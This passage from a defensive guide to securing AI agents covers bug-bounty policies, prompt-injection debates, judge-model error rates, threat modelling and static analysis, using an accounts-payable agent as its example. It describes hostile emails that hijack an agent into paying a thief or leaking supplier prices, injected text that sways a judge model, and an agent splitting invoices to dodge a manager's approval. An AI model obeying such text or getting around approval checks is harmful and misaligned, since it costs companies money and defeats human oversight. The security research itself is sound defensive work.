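Many companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and their rules show where they draw the line in practice. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, collected the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reports and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The policies that did mention them treated different flaws very differently:

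| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (a user gets round the model's own rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model states something false) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they show that vendors accept reports of a broken security guarantee more readily than reports of what the model said. Their reasons for exclusions included too little demonstrable impact (8 cases), "expected model behavior" (7) and lack of reproducibility (5). Carnegie Mellon University researchers helped to build FLARE-AI, a reporting route for AI flaws that do not fit one vendor's rules. It passes reports to an established centre for coordinating disclosure, where experts decide whether to contact the affected vendors.

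Microsoft grades prompt injection by its consequences. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and important if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. An email that makes an agent divert a payment without any action by the user is therefore critical, but one that only makes the agent write a rude reply is not a security matter.

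Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and injections that affect only the attacker. It also requires vulnerabilities to be reproducible on the latest version. The top listed award is $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses, compared with $30,000 for code injection. According to TecnetOne's company blog, the engineer John Russell reported four Copilot issues, and Microsoft refused to treat any of them as vulnerabilities. One was an exposed system prompt, so the refusal in that case is consistent with the published rules.

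Google seems to judge a prompt injection by its effect. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data are in scope and earn the highest rewards. An injection that does either presumably qualifies. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered these issues earlier, accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Google takes complaints about content through a feedback button in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need to retrain the model.

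OpenAI is unusual in setting a number. Under the rules that OpenAI (2026) published in March, a report that hostile text can hijack a user's agent qualifies only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. This is a reasonable threshold for staff who have to confirm a stranger's report in a few attempts, but it would be a poor one for releasing an agent. If one fraudulent email in fifty diverts a payment, the finding falls far below OpenAI's threshold. A thief who sends fifty such emails still has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts are independent:

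$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Most of these schemes don't obviously cover misbehavior that involves no attacker. Microsoft's grades for prompt injection all depend on what the flaw "allows an attacker" to do, and Google excludes alignment issues. OpenAI accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material, but it handles them under a safety program for problems that need not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The agent that splits an invoice to avoid a manager's approval might qualify under that program.

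### Is a failure rate a vulnerability?

Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually a means of delivering an attack, and that the actual flaw is whatever the application then lets the model do. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, estimates from experience that this is true in around 95 percent of cases. The post describes an assistant that leaks a summary of a user's email in three ways: through an image that the application loads, an outgoing email, and a web request. The hostile email plays much the same role each time, but each leak needs a different fix. The developer has to restrict where images come from, require approval for outgoing email, or stop the assistant from opening URLs that it composed itself. Thacker complains that some companies treat such reports as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection".

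Miessler (2025) replied a day later, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, that it is. Miessler argues that the industry calls SQL injection a vulnerability because the database can treat data as commands, and a language model can do the same. A weakness is still a vulnerability if a company has to live with it, just as the Pope's security team counts closeness to crowds as a vulnerability even though the Pope has to walk among them. Miessler also worries that engineers who dismiss the problem as simply how models work will stop looking for designs that avoid it. But Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programs exist to fix specific, acute problems.

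Thacker's view seems more useful for the public registers, because a CVE number for the confusion of instructions with data would not help customers decide which products to update. That confusion is present in every product that gives a language model outside text, whereas the confusion behind a SQL injection is in one line of one product. NVIDIA similarly argues that individual models are usually the wrong scope for CVE numbers, since the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. The CVE program's working group on AI also told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications, and it has drafted guidance on when an AI flaw should get a number.

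For a team testing its own agent, though, Thacker's exception matters more than you would expect from the 5 percent figure. The exception is an assistant that reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert. Hostile text in a log could make it ignore a real intrusion. No permission can be removed to prevent this, and having a human review every event would make the assistant pointless. Thacker accepts that injection is itself the vulnerability here and that it is hard to fix.

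The accounts-payable agent makes the same sort of decision. Suppose a genuine supplier with an approved account bills twice for one delivery and words the second invoice so that the agent treats it as a bill for a separate delivery. The agent uses only permissions it needs, and the money goes to an account on file. Unless the company keeps delivery records that ordinary code can check, it relies on the model's judgement to catch the duplicate.

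What counts as the vulnerability depends on whether ordinary code can enforce the rule the agent broke. If it can, as with a ban on payments to unapproved accounts, the vulnerability is the missing check, and the model's failure rate mainly indicates how urgent the repair is. If it cannot, the team should record the failure rate itself as it would any other security flaw, and someone in the company has to decide how high a rate is tolerable.

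### Deciding whether a run went wrong

On the old order page, the fuzzer detected a problem from a database syntax error. Agents rarely produce such a clear signal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correct agent behavior as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different runs are acceptable, so a test can't compare the result with one expected answer.

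The most dependable oracle is a check on the state the agent leaves behind, rather than on what it wrote. The team gives the agent a simulated bank, and after each run a few lines of code compare the scheduled payments with the list of approved accounts. The result is a yes or no that doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state. Some public agent benchmarks, including τ-bench and OSWorld, score the final state in a similar way.

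A check on the bank's records misses harm that occurs elsewhere. If the agent tells the thief when the manager will be on holiday, the records still show only correct payments. They also show nothing wrong if the agent tries to pay the thief and the payment tool refuses. The company loses nothing in that case, but the model has still failed, and the same failure could lead to a theft if the tool is later changed.

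Rules about the sequence of tool calls can catch the refused attempt. This sequence is part of what Huo and colleagues call the trajectory, the full record of a run, which includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A team might require that the agent query an order before paying for it and never request a payment to an account number whose only source is an email. Such rules raise false alarms when a legitimate run takes a route their author did not foresee, for example when a manager approves a supplier's new account by email.

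Few teams seem to write these checks. Huo and colleagues observe that several commercial products record trajectories, but that developers mostly read them while debugging and rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of tests addressed anything beyond basic function, such as security or performance.

Property-based testing extends either sort of check to inputs that nobody wrote by hand. The tester states a property that must hold for every input, such as "no email causes a payment to an account not on file", and a program generates many emails to look for one that violates it.

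A metamorphic test is useful when the tester doesn't know the right answer for an input but does know how the answers to two inputs should relate. For example, rewording an invoice or reversing the order of two unrelated emails should not change the payee. The test runs the agent on both versions and compares the payees.

If the payees differ, at least one run was wrong, but both may be wrong even if they match, since an agent that pays the thief under either wording passes the test. A difference also doesn't prove that the wording caused it. If the agent chooses the same wrong account in 5 percent of runs regardless of the wording, 9.5 percent of pairs will disagree by chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). To find out whether the wording caused the difference, the tester has to run each version many times and compare the failure rates. Somebody should also check that the rewording preserves the meaning,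 because removing the words "half now, half on delivery" from an invoice should change the payment.

### A second model as judge

Some rules are very hard to write as code. The agent must not reveal one supplier's prices to another, but it could break that rule without quoting a figure, for example by writing that a competitor charges about a tenth less. A team can give the rule and the record of the run to a second language model, called a judge, and ask whether the run broke the rule. The judge can recognise a paraphrase that a text search would miss. It also makes mistakes, and when real failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them even if its error rate is low.

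Suppose the agent really fails in 1 percent of runs, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 2 percent of clean runs. In 10,000 runs there are 100 failures, which produce 100 correct alarms. The other 9,900 runs are clean, and 2 percent of them produce 198 false alarms. Of the 298 alarms, about two thirds are false. In general, if $r$ is the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the judge catches and $q$ the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

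$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)q}$$

The same judge looks much better on a bad agent and much worse on a good one:

| True failure rate | Real alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

These errors distort any release gate based on the raw number of alarms. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 percent, the judge flags 2.98 percent of runs, so a gate set at 2 percent would block the agent even though its true rate is below that limit. If the developers then halved the true rate to 0.5 percent, the flagged share would fall only to 2.49 percent, and they might conclude that their work had achieved little.

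A team can correct for this if people have checked enough of the judge's verdicts by hand to estimate $s$ and $q$. If $a$ is the share of runs flagged, the true rate is $(a-q)/(s-q)$, or 1 percent in the example. But when failures are rare, a small error in $q$ can change the result a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5 percent of clean runs, the same 2.98 percent of runs flagged implies a true rate of about 0.5 percent. The team would need to hand-check a few thousand clean runs to tell which value of $q$ is right.

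A record that misled the judge once will probably mislead it again, so asking twice helps less than it would if the judge's errors were independent. With independent errors, two rounds would cut the 198 false alarms to about 4. The judge may also read the supplier's email as part of the record, so the text that hijacked the agent could influence the verdict too. The judge could then pass a failed run, and nobody reviews a run that raised no alarm. It is therefore safer to let exact checks decide whatever they can, use the judge only for rules that code cannot express, and have people read a random sample of the runs it passed as well as the ones it flagged.

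## Which flaws can be found at the design stage?

A team can threat-model the accounts-payable agent as soon as it knows which tools the agent will have and who can send it text. The team can look for dangerous combinations of permissions and write down the rules that the code will have to enforce. Finding coding mistakes and measuring how often the agent fails are only possible once it has been built.

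### Drawing the agent

Threat models usually start from a data flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) describes the diagram's four elements: processes (running code), data stores, external entities (people, or code outside the team's control) and the data flows that connect them. Later versions of the diagram add trust boundaries, which separate zones that the team trusts to different degrees.

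In the agent's diagram, the external entities are the suppliers, the managers and the bank. The data stores are the inbox, the order database and the record of the run. The processes are the scaffold, the model and the four tools. A supplier's email goes into the inbox, through the inbox tool to the scaffold, and from there into the model's prompt. The model's reply goes back to the scaffold, which passes the request in it to a tool.

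The trust boundaries between the suppliers and the company, and between the company and the bank, are clear, but those inside the agent are easier to get wrong. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, defined eight trust boundaries, treated flows that cross them as potential attack paths and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. The accounts-payable team might draw one boundary around the scaffold, the model and the tools because the company runs all of them. If the team then made the same assumption as the study, it would not examine the flow from the model to the payment tool, which a hijacked model would use to send money to a thief.

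*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, draws one boundary where untrusted text enters the prompt and another where the model's output reaches the code that runs the tools. The accounts-payable diagram needs both. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the team should trust its requests about as much as requests from the stranger.

### What STRIDE finds

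STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. The team goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could occur at each element, or at each flow between elements. For the agent, this might produce the following list:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief writes from an address that looks like a supplier's |
| Tampering | Someone changes the account number on an invoice before it arrives |
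| Repudiation | A manager denies approving a payment, and the log shows only that the agent made it |
| Information disclosure | The agent emails one supplier's prices to another |
| Denial of service | Thousands of fake invoices delay the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger's email causes a payment that only staff may order |

This work takes an afternoon and is useful because several of the threats have ordinary countermeasures, such as checking where an email really came from, logging the email behind each payment and limiting how many invoices one sender can submit.

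The elevation-of-privilege entry is less helpful. In a conventional program, it usually points to a specific path, such as a page that forgets to check whether the user has logged in. The agent has a valid login for every tool, and an email it has just read can prompt it to call any of them at any step. If it pays a thief, the bank still receives a correctly formed instruction from the right program with the right password. *TRACE* (2026), which compares threat modelling methods, criticises STRIDE's categories for not covering who is acting or whether that actor had permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions an agent may take.

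STRIDE also focuses on one element or flow at a time, but the price leak involves three tools in sequence. A team that asks only what an attacker could do will probably miss the agent that splits a large invoice to avoid a manager's approval.

### Threat lists made for agents

Several extensions of these methods cover AI. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, maintains a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models. One entry is "excessive agency", which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe without human oversight. OWASP also publishes lists for agents, with threats such as hijacked goals and misused tools.

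MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into seven layers, from the model up to the other agents the system interacts with, and the team looks for threats in each layer and between layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that teams cannot use STRIDE or OWASP's list for language models to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use.

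There is some evidence that the newer methods find more threats, but it is weaker than it looks. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to analyse a Google protocol for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf, and catalogued 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. It produced 124 threat scenarios, which fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. None of the scenarios described a threat missing from the catalogue.

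STRIDE-GPT missed only one of the nine threats in which the system attributes an action to the wrong authority. It missed four of the ten in which the agent authorises something the user did not intend, the group closest to a diverted payment. It also missed four of the seven that concern missing or misleading evidence about who did what. The last result is odd because repudiation is one of STRIDE's own categories, and it may reflect the STRIDE-GPT program more than the STRIDE method.

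The comparison favors MAESTRO because the researchers used their own MAESTRO catalogue as the answer key. They built that catalogue themselves but ran only a single automated STRIDE pass for each deployment. Fully or partly finding two thirds of the threats is arguably a good result for such a quick pass.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a system closer to the accounts-payable agent. A small company uses the system to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. The researchers applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI and compared the results with OWASP's list for language models. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, while the other two, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, identified it for all four processes that use a language model. But those two covered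 only four of the nine OWASP categories that applied to the system, and none of the three methods identified excessive agency.

The study covered one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which categories. Still, the result suggests that teams find prompt injection more reliably when their method names it. Seven of the company's developers read the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The lack of any warning about excessive agency matters more for an agent that can make payments. Two simple design rules address that problem.

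### Private data, hostile text and a way out

The lethal trifecta also serves as a design rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people who combine tools to avoid it entirely. To apply the rule, the team asks three questions about every tool:

- Can it return text that an outsider wrote? The inbox tool can.
- Can it return private data? The order query can, and so can the inbox tool, because the inbox also holds other suppliers' correspondence.
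- Can it carry data to an outsider? The email tool can. The payment tool might too, if the model writes the reference text that the payee sees on a bank statement.

The last question takes the most imagination to answer. Willison calls the ways data could leave the system "almost limitless" and counts tools that only load an image or offer the user a link to click among them.

The agent has all three properties, so the team has to remove one. The agent needs to read invoices and orders to do its job, so the team should remove its ability to email people outside the company. The agent can still write to colleagues, while ordinary code sends each supplier a fixed confirmation and fills in the payment reference. Letting the agent email only suppliers on file would not be enough, because a registered supplier may be the one who wants a competitor's prices.

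Willison acknowledges that the rule covers only data theft. Restricting the accounts-payable agent's outgoing email would remove the dangerous combination, but a fraudulent invoice could still cause the agent to pay a thief.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule covers payments as well. Its model was a rule for conventional code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to choose no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

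- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the team has another reliable way to validate them.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state but objected to the label "safe" for the combination of A and C in Meta's diagram. An agent that takes instructions from strangers and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only affect systems that don't matter, such as an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

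On Ayzenberg's reading, a payment tool gives an agent both B and C, so an agent with only an inbox and a payment tool breaks the rule.

The accounts-payable agent has all three properties, and the team could remove any of them:

- Without A, the agent would read email only from trusted senders. GitHub offers a comparable control, which GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes: it filters what an agent reads according to the author's standing in the project. Most invoices do come from known suppliers, but a thief can take over a known supplier's mailbox, and a known supplier can cheat.
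- Without B, the agent would have no access to real orders or the real bank. This is fine for a test and useless for paying invoices.
- Without C, the agent would prepare payments and emails, and a person would approve them.

Removing C fits the job best, so under the Rule of Two the agent can no longer schedule payments or send email unsupervised.

A clerk who approves two hundred payments a day will soon stop reading them. Meta concedes that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule will be hard to apply to background processes where human approval is disruptive. But there are other ways to restrict C. In Meta's example of an email assistant, it is enough to let the assistant send new messages only to trusted recipients. Similarly, the payment tool could pay automatically when ordinary code confirms that the account is on file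 and the amount matches an approved order, and refer everything else to a manager. A strict reader might say that this breaks the rule because the agent would still change state, but it is probably the better design because the manager sees only the unusual cases.

The words "within a session" also leave a gap. If the scaffold saves notes from today's emails in the agent's memory, tomorrow's session may begin with a stranger's text already in the prompt. The team should treat memory as an untrustworthy input unless it controls what gets saved there. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so it wouldn't stop the agent from misreading a duplicate invoice and paying it.

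### Toxic flow analysis

Both design rules apply to the agent's permissions as a whole, while toxic flow analysis looks for particular sequences of tools that could do harm. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, published the method in July 2025. The method followed a case in which an agent connected to GitHub could leak data from a private project after reading a public message there. Invariant Labs stressed that this flaw arises even when every tool is trustworthy.

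The method starts by labelling the tools. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* uses four labels, and one tool may have several. An untrusted content tool returns text that could be malicious. A private data tool exposes private data to the agent. A public sink can send information to an attacker. A destructive tool does something irreversible, such as sending money.

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink | Destructive |
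|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Query orders | No | Yes | No | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | No |
| Schedule payment | No | No | No | Yes |

These labels assume that the team has not yet restricted the email tool, and that ordinary code writes the payment reference.

The analysis then builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could use its tools. Because an agent may combine its tools in any way, Invariant Labs argues that the analysis has to consider every combination. Four tools form 15 combinations, not counting the empty one.

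Next, the analysis searches for two harmful patterns. A data leak flow needs untrusted content, private data and a public sink. A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a destructive tool. Six of the 15 combinations contain at least one of these patterns, and all six come down to three sequences:

| Sequence | Type | Possible harm | Change that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox, schedule payment | Destructive | Money goes to a thief | Code refuses accounts that are not on file |
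| Read inbox, query orders, send email | Data leak | A competitor learns a supplier's prices | The tool can write only to colleagues |
| Read inbox, send email | Data leak | An outsider receives other suppliers' correspondence | The tool can write only to colleagues |

Finally, the analysis scores the sequences so that the team knows which to deal with first, though Invariant Labs' announcement gives no formula for the score. A team working by hand could consider how bad the result would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily an outsider could start the sequence. Anyone who can send an email can start all three sequences. The payment ranks first because the company may not get the money back.

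The number of sequences follows from the number of tools with each label. If $u$ tools return untrusted content, $p$ return private data, $s$ are public sinks and $d$ are destructive, the number of harmful sequences is

$$u \times p \times s + u \times d$$

The count for the accounts-payable agent is 1 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A proposed tool that looks up suppliers on the web would return text written by strangers. It would also be a public sink, because a web request can carry data out. Adding it would raise the count to 2 × 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10. The team can calculate this from a design document before anyone writes the tool.

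### Too many warnings

The main objection to toxic flow analysis is that a general-purpose agent has so many tools that nearly every design raises a warning. With ten untrusted content tools, ten private data tools, five public sinks and five destructive tools, the formula gives 550 sequences. Such agents also tend to have broad access. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* assumes that the company's own agents can use every available tool when it assesses them against the three-part rule. GitLab's chat agents get the same access to GitLab data as the user who started them.

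*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It found that 8.7 percent of the tools could be used in an attack that steals private data, and 27.2 percent of the servers had at least one such tool. If a company connected its agent to five of these servers at random, the chance of including at least one such tool would be about 80 percent (1 − 0.728<sup>5</sup>). Companies don't choose servers at random, and one risky tool isn't necessarily enough for an attack, but the figure shows how quickly design-stage warnings would accumulate.

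Some warnings are also of little use. For example, skills.sh's *implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning* (2026), a page about an add-on that helps agents set up security scanning, shows a medium-risk warning from Snyk because the add-on reads GitHub data that outsiders may have written. The add-on has to read this data to work.

A worst-case analysis avoids this objection because it doesn't require predicting the model's behavior. The analyst assumes that the model obeys every hostile instruction and works out what could happen. If a design has no path from a stranger's text to a payment, that remains true whatever the text says and whichever model is used, whereas a failure rate measured on English emails may not hold for Portuguese ones or for next month's model.

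The reply is convincing for a design that passes. For a design that fails, the analysis does not distinguish a model that obeys hostile emails half the time from one that does so once in a million runs, and the team may reasonably want to know which it has. However, the team can prevent all 550 sequences by restricting at most ten tools, because every sequence ends in a public sink or a destructive tool. Requiring approval for ten tools may make a general-purpose agent tiresome to use, but the team can weigh that drawback before building it. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) still describes the method as a primary technique for examining agents.

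A more serious weakness is that the result depends on correct labels and a complete list of tools. If suppliers can add comments to their orders, the order query returns untrusted content too, and the table above is wrong. A yes-or-no label also can't express a partial restriction, so the payment tool would still count as destructive after the team had limited it to accounts on file.

Automated scanners have similar problems. Snyk's *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) explains that the company uses AI classifiers to label tools, and that its scanner would have missed an attack on the programming assistant Cursor because it covered only tools that users had installed. The attack relied on tools built into Cursor, so Snyk extended the scanner to cover built-in tools. A design diagram can also become incomplete if programmers add a tool without updating it, which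 is one reason to recover the graph from the source code once the code exists.

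## What can be found by reading an agent's code and components?

Once the accounts-payable agent exists as code, the team can check whether the code matches the design diagram and look for mistakes too small to appear there. Static analysis catches many such mistakes in ordinary software, but it must be adapted for agents, because the step that connects a supplier's email to a payment happens inside the model and no line of code describes it.

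### The gap at the model

Taint analysers such as Facebook's Zoncolan build a summary of each function by reading its code. In the agent, they can follow a supplier's email from the inbox tool into the prompt, and an account number from the model's reply to the payment tool.

An analyser cannot summarise what a model call does, because the model's behaviour is not written as code. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat the model's reply as opaque and never mark it as untrusted, so they lose track of any data flow that passes through the model.

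This gap can hide even the old SQL injection. Suppose the query tool contains the same vulnerable line as the web page did. On the web page, the order reference came from a form, which analysers for web code recognise as a source. In the agent, the model supplies it as an argument. An analyser that doesn't treat this argument as untrusted will miss the injection.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* tested the code analysers Semgrep and CodeQL on 217 publicly reported flaws in OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that runs on the user's own computer. With their standard rules, Semgrep found 21.7 percent of the flaws and CodeQL found 13.8 percent. With extra rules for parts that agents have and web applications lack, such as prompt builders and tool dispatchers, Semgrep found 66.8 percent and CodeQL found 75.1 percent. The researchers wrote the extra rules from 229 earlier flaws before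 collecting the 217, so they could not have fitted the rules to the test. However, the scoring was generous, because a flaw counted as found if the analyser raised any alarm in a file that the eventual repair changed, even if the alarm was about something else.

Some analysers cover one side of the gap. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* documents a check, in an analyser for PHP code, that treats the prompt as a sink and warns when user input can enter it. This is useful where outsiders should have no influence on the prompt, but the accounts-payable team would learn from it only that the agent reads email.

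*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, treats the model's reply as a source of untrusted data. It uses a list of 97 standard ways to call a model and 236 dangerous operations, such as running a system command. It also uses a language model to recognise functions that developers have wrapped around those calls. It found 27 of 35 known flaws. When run on 4,772 public code repositories, it reported 101 paths from a model's reply to a dangerous operation, spread across 75 repositories. Developers had confirmed seven of these as vulnerabilities when the paper appeared.

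A language model also reviews TaintP2X's findings and discards a path if the prompt was fixed text that no user could influence, or if the code properly checks the reply before using it. This review raised the share of correct reports from 36 percent (95 of 263) to 68 percent (78 of 114). It also discarded 17 correct reports, which is a real drawback in a security tool.

### Assuming that the model can pass on anything

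To connect the two sides, the analyser needs a rule for the model call. The cautious rule is to assume that anything in the prompt can influence anything in the reply, so any input can reach the arguments of any tool the model can call. This is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every flow that can happen and some that never will. Toxic flow analysis makes the same assumption at the design stage, but it uses a hand-written list of tools, whereas a static analyser can work out the list from the code.

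Xu and colleagues measured how many false alarms the cautious rule raises. They took 62 Python files that call a model and also contain a dangerous operation, and paired each input to the prompt with each such operation, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the input could influence the operation. The cautious rule flags all 353 pairs, so it catches all 110, but only 31 percent of its flags are correct.

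The paper's own method, PRISM, tries to do better by sorting what the model does with each input into 25 categories, such as copying it word for word, translating it, reducing it to a yes or no, and ignoring it. If every category assigned to an input means that its content never reaches the reply, PRISM treats the input as blocked. For the rest, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides whether the reply can reach the dangerous operation. The best version found 93.6 percent of the real flows, and 72.5 percent of its reports were correct.

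Most of that improvement probably came from reading the surrounding code. Only 7 percent of inputs were fully blocked in the larger collection of 8,119 examples that Xu and colleagues used to build the categories. Declaring an input blocked is also risky, because the category describes what a model did with one plausible value, and an attacker can choose a different one. A model might ignore the small print on a thousand invoices and then act on it in the next. The reviewers judged that in 4 of the 30 pairs labelled "ignored", the attacker's text could still influence the operation.

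For an agent that makes payments, it therefore seems better to keep the cautious rule for the model and analyze the ordinary code around it more precisely. The rule is also less crude for agents than it sounds, because the scaffold runs only the tools it has. A model without a payment tool cannot schedule a payment, whatever the prompt contains.

### A graph of the agent

Many programmers use a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and lets them plug in prompts and tools. The connection between the agent and the payment tool may then be a single entry in a list, in the line that creates the agent. The framework calls the payment tool later, when the model outputs a request for it. No function in the company's code calls the tool, so an analyser that looks for function calls finds no connection.

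*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, a static analyser that recognises these declarations. It covers 143 constructs from five Python frameworks, such as those that create an agent, register a tool or hand a task to another agent. From these it builds a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies (such as approval requirements). Component links show which parts belong to which agent, control links show where execution can move next, and data links show where information can travel.

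The main control and data links for the accounts-payable agent would be:

| From | To | Link | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions | Agent | Data | The instructions are part of every prompt |
| Agent | Each of the four tools | Control | The model may ask for any of them at any step |
| Read inbox | Agent | Data | Suppliers' emails enter the prompt |
| Query orders | Agent | Data | Order records enter the prompt |
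| Agent | Send email | Data | The model chooses the recipient and the text |
| Agent | Schedule payment | Data | The model chooses the account, amount and date |

AgentFlow then searches the graph for risky combinations with what its developers call a prompt-to-tool query. The query reports a prompt $p$, an agent $a$ and a sensitive tool $c$ when all of these hold:

$$p \xrightarrow{\text{data}} a, \qquad a \xrightarrow{\text{control}} c, \qquad a \xrightarrow{\text{arguments}} c$$

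The prompt can influence the agent, the agent can call the tool, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments. The last condition excludes tools that take no input, such as one that only starts a fixed nightly backup.

The published query starts from prompts and instructions. The accounts-payable team would also want it to start from the inbox tool's results, and the graph already has the data link for this. The query would then return two combinations that run from the inbox through the agent, one to the payment tool and the other to the email tool.

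The data links can also run through several agents. Suppose the team splits the work so that one agent summarizes the emails and another schedules payments from the summaries. Neither agent has both tools, so checking each agent separately would find nothing. The query still finds the path because the summaries are a data link between the two agents. The path is a real risk, since a summary can include the thief's account number.

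The graph doesn't show what happens inside a tool. The path from the inbox to the payment tool looks the same whether or not the tool refuses accounts that are not on file. An approval step does appear as a node between the agent and the tool, but the query as defined still counts paths that run through it. A person has to review each report to decide whether the check on the path is good enough.

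### How often AgentFlow was right

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub and flagged 238 of them, or 4.4 percent. Those programs contained 4,357 risky combinations. In 129 programs, the model could influence a tool that sends information out; in 74, a tool that handles files; in 42, a database query; and in 41, a tool that runs commands or code. The median analysis took 14 seconds, fast enough to repeat on every code change.

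Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 errors, AgentFlow had traced a real flow into an operation they considered harmless. Thirteen of these operations only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators that could not run general code.

A tool that only reads data can still contribute to harm, depending on the agent's other tools. The accounts-payable agent's order query cannot change anything, but it is one step in leaking a supplier's prices to a competitor. A team with an agent like this should look at such "errors" before dismissing them.

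The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and nine had a risk it should have reported. The main causes of these misses were commands hidden inside developers' own wrapper functions and tools attached while the program was running. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. A team can strengthen that evidence by attaching tools only in the framework's standard way, so that the analyser can find them all.

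### Counting operations, paths and vulnerabilities

AgentSecGraph, another analyser for agents, produces far larger numbers because it counts security-sensitive operations, such as running a command, writing a file or contacting a server. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, ran it on 67 repositories and found 23,866 of these operations. Cui does not call them vulnerabilities. Most software has to perform them, and the risk depends on who can influence them.

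Cui gives the example of three tools that each run a system command. The first passes the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces the input with fixed text, so the agent can't influence the command. The third accepts the input only if it is on a list of allowed commands. A search for dangerous operations treats all three alike. AgentSecGraph records whether outside data may reach each operation and whether something resembling a check comes before it. It found evidence of such a data flow for 41 percent of the operations and of a possible check for 13 percent.

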